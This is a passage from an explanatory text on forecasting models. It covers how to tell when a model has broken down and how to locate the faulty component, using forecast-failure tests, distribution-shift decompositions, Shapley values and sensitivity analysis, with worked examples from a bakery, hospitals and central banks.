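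These adjustments can also be harder to check than a model's fitted numbers. If a manager adds 30 loaves from experience and tells nobody, the chain can't find out whether such guesses help, and it loses the knowledge when the manager leaves. The Bank's staff, by contrast, recorded the committee's judgements and could in principle test them against what happened. But a forecaster can also record adjustments to a crude rule, and the Bank's records did not stop old judgements from accumulating.

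A stronger reply is that a crude model may not provide the information needed. Like last week's flu figure, an equation that uses only past inflation can't be used to compare policies. Nor could the Bank have used it to work out how much of its 2021 error came from energy prices. Since November 2025 the Bank's quarterly reports have included alternative paths for interest rates, which staff can produce only with a model of how rates affect the economy.

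However, a detailed model is useful for such questions only if someone maintains it. By 2024, staff no longer trusted COMPASS to predict the effects of interest rates and used a satellite model instead.

A central bank can use simple rules for its decisions and still keep detailed models to study those rules. Lloyd and colleagues describe a Bank framework in which forecasts may be the best guide to setting interest rates when uncertainty is low, while a rule based on current conditions may be more robust when uncertainty is high and hard to measure. Staff tried several such rules on the February 2023 forecast, and needed a detailed model to compare their effects. A rule that responded to current inflation brought inflation down faster but reduced output more than one that did not respond to the temporary peak.

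## Finding the component that does the harm

In the inflation and pay example, repairing the central model made the pay forecast worse because another team had fitted its model to the old fault. The same problem can mislead anyone who tests a model one component at a time. A model with dozens of components has many possible sources of error, some of which may partly cancel out.

A search for the faulty component can follow five steps:

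1. Compare the model with a crude rule on data from after the suspected change.
2. Find out when the model's accuracy fell.
3. Split the fall between changes in the inputs and changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome.
4. Remove components singly and together, and see which version forecasts best.
5. Check that version on fresh data, which played no part in the first four steps.

### Comparing with a crude rule and dating the fall

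A crude rule shows whether the outcome has become harder to forecast. Suppose a model's average squared error rises from 5 to 10. If the crude rule's error rises from 8 to 13 over the same months, the outcome has probably become noisier, and the model's components may all be working properly. If the crude rule's error stays at 8, the model has probably developed a fault.

Comparing the model with two crude rules, one adaptive and one fixed, helps because only the adaptive rule recovers soon after a location shift. If the model's errors stay large after the adaptive rule has recovered, its forecasts are probably still returning to an outdated level.

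Averaging forecast errors over a long period can hide a failure. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that both the Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters predicted too little US inflation in the 1970s and too much for two decades after 1980. Those errors partly cancel over the whole period, so Rossi recommends measuring accuracy over short stretches.

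Short failures are also easy to miss because a long-run average dilutes them. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) gives the example of a model that does badly for a few years and then recovers. If its squared error is normally 4 but rises to 12 for eight quarters out of 40, the 40-quarter average is 5.6, which looks like a mild deterioration. A rolling eight-quarter average would climb to 12 and then fall back, showing roughly when the trouble began and ended. The forecaster can then look for a new law, a redesigned website or a changed definition from about that time.

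### Tests for constant parameters and for forecast failure

Statisticians have formal tests for both kinds of change. With a constancy test, a forecaster checks whether the parameter values that best fit the data have changed. In the Chow test, the forecaster picks a date, fits the model separately to the data before and after it, and checks whether the two fits differ by more than chance would explain. If the date is unknown, the forecaster can use Andrews's version, which tries many dates and uses the largest difference. Its threshold is stricter because, when many dates are tried, one is likely to look unusual by chance.

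The CUSUM test adds up a model's errors as they arrive. If a bakery's average weekly sales drop by 20 loaves, the errors add up to about 80 loaves after four weeks. Chance alone would typically give a total of about 20, so the drop soon stands out.

A test for forecast failure measures the forecasts instead of the fitted numbers. In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) define the "surprise loss" as the loss on a new forecast, such as its squared error, minus the average loss on the fitting data. The model has broken down if the average surprise loss is well above zero relative to its sampling error.

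Some surprise is normal even when nothing has changed. The bakery's ten-Tuesday average has an expected squared error of 90 on the Tuesdays used to calculate it and 110 on a new one, because an average tends to fit its own data more closely than new data. Giacomini and Rossi provide a correction for this gap.

The two kinds of test can disagree. In Hendry and Mizon's simulation where two large changes cancelled out, a constancy test could detect a change even though the forecasts hadn't failed. Forecasts can also get worse while the fitted numbers stay right, for example if customers become less predictable. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to test forecast accuracy directly. But a constancy test may be better at detecting whether a particular number has changed.

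Giacomini and Rossi say that most constancy tests also can't distinguish a changed relationship from a changed mix of inputs. Their test avoids this by keeping the old fitted numbers throughout. It can be better than constancy tests at detecting changes that come and go, though constancy tests are better at detecting permanent ones. When they applied it to a standard model that predicts US inflation from unemployment, they found some evidence of a breakdown, which they linked to volatile inflation and changes in the Federal Reserve's policy.

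A test based on few forecasts may miss a real failure. In *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual tests guard mainly against false alarms, and propose also weighing the cost of a missed failure. In the last section, each month of delay cost the bakery chain £30,000. If an investigation costs £6,000 and would save one month of delay if there is a fault, it is worth starting as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. A forecaster who waited for the usual standard of proof would often start too late.

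Neither kind of test shows which component is at fault, and a failed test is not in itself a reason to drop the model. In Casini's example, a correct model forecasts badly during a volatile period but might do better if it were fitted to a longer stretch of data.

### Six sources of forecast error

The pattern of the errors gives a first clue to their cause. Hendry splits a forecast's error into six parts that add up to it. The table explains them in plain terms, with examples from the bakery.

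| Source of error | Example | Can it keep errors on one side? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Some customers happen not to want bread | No |
| Missing information | The baker ignores the weather | No, unless the average weather changes |
| A change after the forecast | A rival shop opens | Yes, if average sales move |
| A wrong equation | A straight line stands in for a curve | Not on average, until something shifts |
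| Wrong starting data | A new assistant counts rolls as loaves | Yes, if the mistake is new |
| Estimated numbers | The average comes from only ten Tuesdays | Yes, but usually by a small amount |

A wrong equation rarely produces one-sided errors in a stable system, because fitting normally makes the errors on the old data average zero. A long-standing mistake in the data, such as always counting rolls as loaves, is harmless because the fitted average already includes it. Errors in the estimated numbers can make predictions consistently too high or too low until the next refit, but with ten Tuesdays of data, the typical error in the average is only about 3 loaves.

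A shift moves from one row of the table to another as time passes. If the rival opens after the baker has made a forecast, the lost sales belong in the third row. By the following week, if the baker hasn't updated the formula, the same loss belongs in the fourth row because the equation no longer describes the shop. One event can therefore throw off every later forecast in the same direction, which is why Hendry blames location shifts for most forecast failures.

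Nobody can observe the six parts separately, and Hendry notes other ways to divide the error. But a forecaster can separate the average error from the scatter around it. In the Bank of England's three-year unemployment forecasts for 2015–19, the average error was 1.0 point and the typical error 1.1, so the average error accounts for 1.0²/1.1², or 83%, of the squared error. For 2022–25 the same calculation gives 4%. The first figure suggests a shift or a newly mismeasured input, and the second suggests chance or missing information.

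### Changed inputs and changed relationships

A model's accuracy can fall because the cases it already predicted poorly become more common, or because the same kind of case now turns out differently. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to measure how much each contributes.

Suppose a hospital model is wrong about 10% of routine patients and 30% of complex ones, and 80% of patients are routine. Then the hospital takes more complex patients, so only 20% are routine, and a change in treatment raises the model's error rate on complex patients to 40%. Its overall error rate rises from 14% to 34%.

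To compare the old and new relationships fairly, Cai and colleagues use a shared mix made up of cases that are common both before and after the change. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the old patients and q of the new ones, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

p × q / (p + q)

Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16 for both kinds of patient, so the shared mix is half routine and half complex.

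| Mix of patients | Error rates | Overall error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (80% routine) | Old | 14% | – |
| Shared (50% routine) | Old | 20% | 6 points |
| Shared (50% routine) | New | 25% | 5 points |
| New (20% routine) | New | 34% | 9 points |

The changed mix of patients accounts for 6 + 9 = 15 points of the increase, and the changed relationship for 5. Real patients don't fall into two distinct groups, so the researchers train a second model to tell old cases from new ones. The cases it can't confidently classify as old or new count most in the shared mix.

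The three increases suggest different remedies. If the first is large, the modeller can refit the model with more weight on old cases that resemble the new ones. If the second is large, the model may need new outcome data or an input it lacks. If the third is large, the modeller has reason to collect data on kinds of case that used to be rare. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third is partly arbitrary.

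In one test, researchers trained a model to predict who had a job in West Virginia and used it in Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70% without any Maryland training data.

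In two further tests, the mix of ages in the training data caused the errors. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and data from all ages raised this to 73%. When the data included older people but overrepresented young ones, giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The method correctly identified which case needed new data. But the researchers had created these faults themselves, and a modeller who didn't know about the missing education data would have had to guess what was missing.

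A remedy for one cause can make the other worse. Cai and colleagues also studied a method for classifying satellite images that makes the model represent old and new inputs similarly. It reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from changed relationships, and the model did no better on new images than an ordinarily trained one.

The approach requires some outcomes recorded after the change and enough overlap between old and new cases. If every new patient were of a kind the hospital had never treated, it would have no old error rate to compare with the new one.

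### Averaging over orders

The split also depends on which change comes first. In the hospital example, if the mix changes first, the error rises from 14% to 26% and then to 34%, so the changed relationship accounts for 8 points. If the relationship changes first, the error rises from 14% to 16% and then to 34%, so it accounts for only 2. The average is 5. Averaging over every possible order like this gives the Shapley value, which comes from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In this symmetrical example, it agrees with the split that uses the shared mix.

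Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to divide a fall in accuracy among more than two changes, such as shifts in patients' ages, in test results among patients of the same age, and in death rates among patients with the same test results. To use the method, the modeller must know which variables affect which others and have data on all of them. The shifts must also be independent of each other, and the old data must cover every kind of case found in the new data.

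The first requirement matters because the same data can support different diagnoses. If x causes y and the average of x rises, the change in x is responsible for any loss of accuracy. If y causes x and the average of y rises, the accuracy can change by the same amount, but the change in y is responsible. Data on x and y alone generally can't show which of these happened.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the US Midwest, after removing many of the older ones, and tested it on 250 patients from the South. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this rise (29.5%) to age. Adding more older Midwestern patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8%, more than retraining on the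 250 Southern patients, either alone or together with the Midwestern data. The researchers had created the shortage of older patients themselves, but the other shifts occurred naturally and nobody knew their true sizes, so the test can't show whether the method attributed the rest of the rise correctly.

### Newer methods

Newer methods try to avoid some of these requirements. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SHIFT, which doesn't need a map of causes. It first tests whether the model has become much less accurate for any sizeable group of people, then whether a change in only a few inputs could explain the drop.

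The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicted hospital readmissions. When the model moved from a university hospital to one serving a different population, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in one group that made up 42% of the new patients. The number of emergency visits best explained the loss, and it appeared under both changed inputs and changed relationships. That can mean that an input's definition has changed, so the researchers checked and found that the two hospitals had extracted the number differently. After they corrected it, changes in the inputs no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any group.

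This success is unusually clear because the researchers could confirm the cause by looking at how the hospitals produced the data. In general, SHIFT lists an input as a possible explanation when a test fails to rule it out, so with a small dataset it may list many wrong explanations.

The same study compared two repairs to a model of public health insurance that was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. One retrained the model for everyone. The other updated it only for the affected group, using only the inputs that SHIFT had identified. The targeted repair had a c-statistic of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for full retraining, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Full retraining also made the model worse for some people it had served well, which is a reason to prefer a targeted repair when the fault is limited to one group.

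*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), addresses cases where outcomes arrive late or never. Its method separates real changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the inputs, then recreates both on older data with known outcomes to estimate how much accuracy fixing the software would recover. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates.

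*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) diagnoses credit-risk models in a fixed order. It first checks whether a different mix of borrowers explains a decline in performance, then whether changed inputs do, and attributes the rest to the model itself. A fixed order is easy to follow, but the choice of order can affect the result. In the hospital example, checking the patient mix first attributes 8 points to the changed relationship, while averaging over both orders attributes 5.

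*ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain why a model's predictions change from one dataset to another. This can show where to look before outcomes are available, but a change in predictions may be correct. For example, if patients are sicker, a good model should predict higher risks.

### Removing components singly and together

The methods described so far help to explain what changed outside the model. The modeller has to remove components and measure the result to find which one does the harm. Weather modellers can sometimes isolate a faulty process in the first hours of a forecast, before errors from different processes mix, but most forecasters see only the combined error.

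Suppose a model has a sound core with an average squared error of 4, all of it noise. Component I, an input, makes every forecast 3 units too high. Component K, a correction added later, lowers every forecast by 2 units. Together they leave the forecasts 1 unit too high.

| Version | Bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | +1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Without I | −2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Without K | +3 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
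| Without either | 0 | 4 |

Removing either I or K alone makes the forecasts worse. A modeller who tests one component at a time will therefore conclude that both are useful and keep them, although removing both would improve the model. K hides the fault in I, much as later models hide the faults in earlier ones in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues described.

The modeller would have found the answer by starting from the core and adding components. Adding I raises the error from 4 to 13, and adding K raises it from 4 to 8, so both look harmful. But adding components one at a time can miss a pair that helps only in combination. In the money-demand example, people responded to the difference between two interest rates, so a test of one rate alone could understate its value. It is safer to try both adding components to the core and removing them from the full model, and to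 test suspected pairs together, especially a correction and the component it was meant to correct.

Shapley values give a fuller account of the two components by averaging each one's effect over both orders of adding them to the core. Adding I first raises the error by 9, from 4 to 13, while adding it after K lowers the error by 3, from 8 to 5, so its average effect is +3. Adding K first raises the error by 4, while adding it after I lowers the error by 8, for an average of −2. The two averages add up to +1, the difference between the full model's error and the core's.

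This correctly identifies I as the source of the trouble, but removing I and keeping K gives an error of 8, the second worst in the table. K's credit comes only from offsetting I, so without I, K lowers forecasts that were already right. The modeller should either remove both components or remove I and refit K. If K only lowers every forecast, refitting will set it to zero and the error will be 4 either way. If K also does something useful, such as allowing for holidays, refitting can keep that part and drop the offset.

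Sometimes it is best to correct I instead of removing it, as with the interest rate in the money-demand model. Even then, K still has to be removed or refitted.

Shapley values can also fail to show that a model is fragile. Suppose K lowered every forecast by 3 instead of 2. The biases would cancel exactly, the full model would have an error of 4, and both components would have a Shapley value of zero, as if they did nothing. But if a shift then raised I's bias from 3 to 6, the full model's error would rise to 13 while the core's stayed at 4. Shapley values describe the error on the data used to calculate them, and the biases may not cancel on later data.

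Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of components grows. A model with 20 components has 190 pairs and more than a million possible versions, and calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every version. Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many candidates. A modeller can also reduce the number of combinations by grouping related components, or by first checking which components have much effect on the output.

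### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies uncertain inputs within plausible ranges and measures how much each contributes to the spread of the output. Puy and colleagues measure this contribution with two indices. The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that an input causes by itself. The total-order index also includes the variance the input causes in combination with other inputs.

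Suppose a model's output is a + b × c, where the three inputs are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then a causes half the output's variance. The other half comes from b and c together. Neither causes any of it alone, because the effect of each averages to zero over the values of the other. So b and c each have a first-order index of 0 and a total-order index of 0.5. Someone who varied b while holding c at its average would wrongly conclude that b didn't matter.

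Such interactions are an important reason added detail can widen the uncertainty of an estimate. If a model multiplies independent inputs that are each uncertain by 20%, the result is uncertain by 47% with five inputs and 69% with ten. Puy and colleagues found this kind of growth across three models of COVID-19. The simplest followed infection, recovery and fading immunity, the second added vaccination, and the third added different vaccination strategies. The second model's estimates were nearly as precise as the first's, but the third's were the least certain, particularly later in the simulated epidemic, when its extra detail no longer helped to show which strategy was better.

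They recommend choosing a model's level of detail to suit its purpose. A modeller who only needs the likely number of infections could use the first model, and one studying the effect of vaccination could use the second. Their argument concerns models that nobody can check against data. When outcomes are available, a modeller can measure whether the extra detail makes the forecasts more accurate, and the spread matters less.

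### One input in place of eight global models

Sensitivity analysis can also show that most of a model's detail hardly affects its output. In *Irrigated areas drive irrigation water withdrawals*, Puy, Borgonovo and colleagues (2021) examined eight global models that estimate how much water each country uses for irrigation. The models use data on crops, growing seasons, weather, evaporation and irrigation efficiency. The researchers tried to reproduce the results from the area of irrigated land alone, by fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale for each continent.

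Irrigated area explained most of the variation between countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas, usually between about 70% and 95%. In Europe the figure ranged from 50% to 89%, depending mainly on which model's estimates the researchers used. They then compared the range predicted from irrigated area with ten estimates for each country, eight from the models and two from datasets based on official figures. In 99 of 139 countries, at least seven of the ten estimates fell within that range. All ten did in 26 countries, including India, the United States and Brazil.

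Puy (2022) writes in a popular article, *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models*, that the eight models' estimates "can be calculated with a single parameter only". This is slightly overstated, because the predicted ranges were often wide and missed some estimates in most countries. A good fit across countries can also leave large errors for individual ones. If water use typically differs between countries by a factor of ten, a line that explains 80% of the variation on a logarithmic scale is still typically off by a factor of 2.8.

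The comparison also shows only that irrigated area alone can largely reproduce the models' output, and the models may be wrong about how much water farmers use. But independent data on Australian irrigation systems, Colorado counties and US states give the result some support, with irrigated area explaining roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in water use. Much of the models' detail therefore seems to add little to a rough national estimate, but predicting how a different crop or a more efficient sprinkler would change water use still requires a model that includes them.

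### Influential inputs and harmful ones

Irrigated area influences these estimates more than any other input, but removing it would ruin them. Sensitivity analysis measures how much changing an input changes the output. An input does harm if the forecasts would be better without it, and the modeller can find that out only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

An input does serious harm only when it is badly measured and the model responds strongly to it. Chopra and Ziemba's portfolio experiment, for example, measured the damage from errors directly. Irrigated area is worrying because it is influential and five available datasets disagree about it, in some countries by a factor of up to 10,000. The remedy is better maps of irrigated land.

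A harmful component can also have no measured influence. Component I adds the same 3 units to every forecast, so it contributes nothing to the spread of the output unless the analyst varies it. An input with little influence in the past may also matter later, as interest on chequing accounts did after twenty years near zero. Sensitivity analysis helps the analyst decide which inputs to check first, but a low score is weak evidence that an input will stay harmless after a shift.

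### Confirming the repair

A modeller who tries many versions will probably find one that looks better by luck. If removing a pair of components makes no real difference, a test at the usual 5% level will still favour removal about one time in 20. Testing 190 such pairs would produce nine or ten false discoveries on average. The modeller should therefore choose one repair, write down its expected effect, and test it on later outcomes. Running the old model and the crude rule alongside it will show whether the repair helped or forecasting became easier.

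The test may take a long time. In the example with I and K, removing both lowers the average squared error from 5 to 4. The noise in a single forecast makes the measured difference vary by about 4, so with n independent forecasts, the typical error in the average difference is

4 / √n

The true gain of 1 is twice this error when n is 64. Collecting 64 outcomes takes about 15 months with weekly forecasts and 16 years with quarterly ones, during which the system may well shift again. Forecasting for many hospitals or shops produces 64 outcomes much sooner, though the same unexpected event may affect all the outcomes from one week, so each adds less information.

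A central bank that makes one forecast a quarter can't wait for that much evidence. It has to look for the cause directly, as the hospital researchers did when they checked how each hospital had counted emergency visits.
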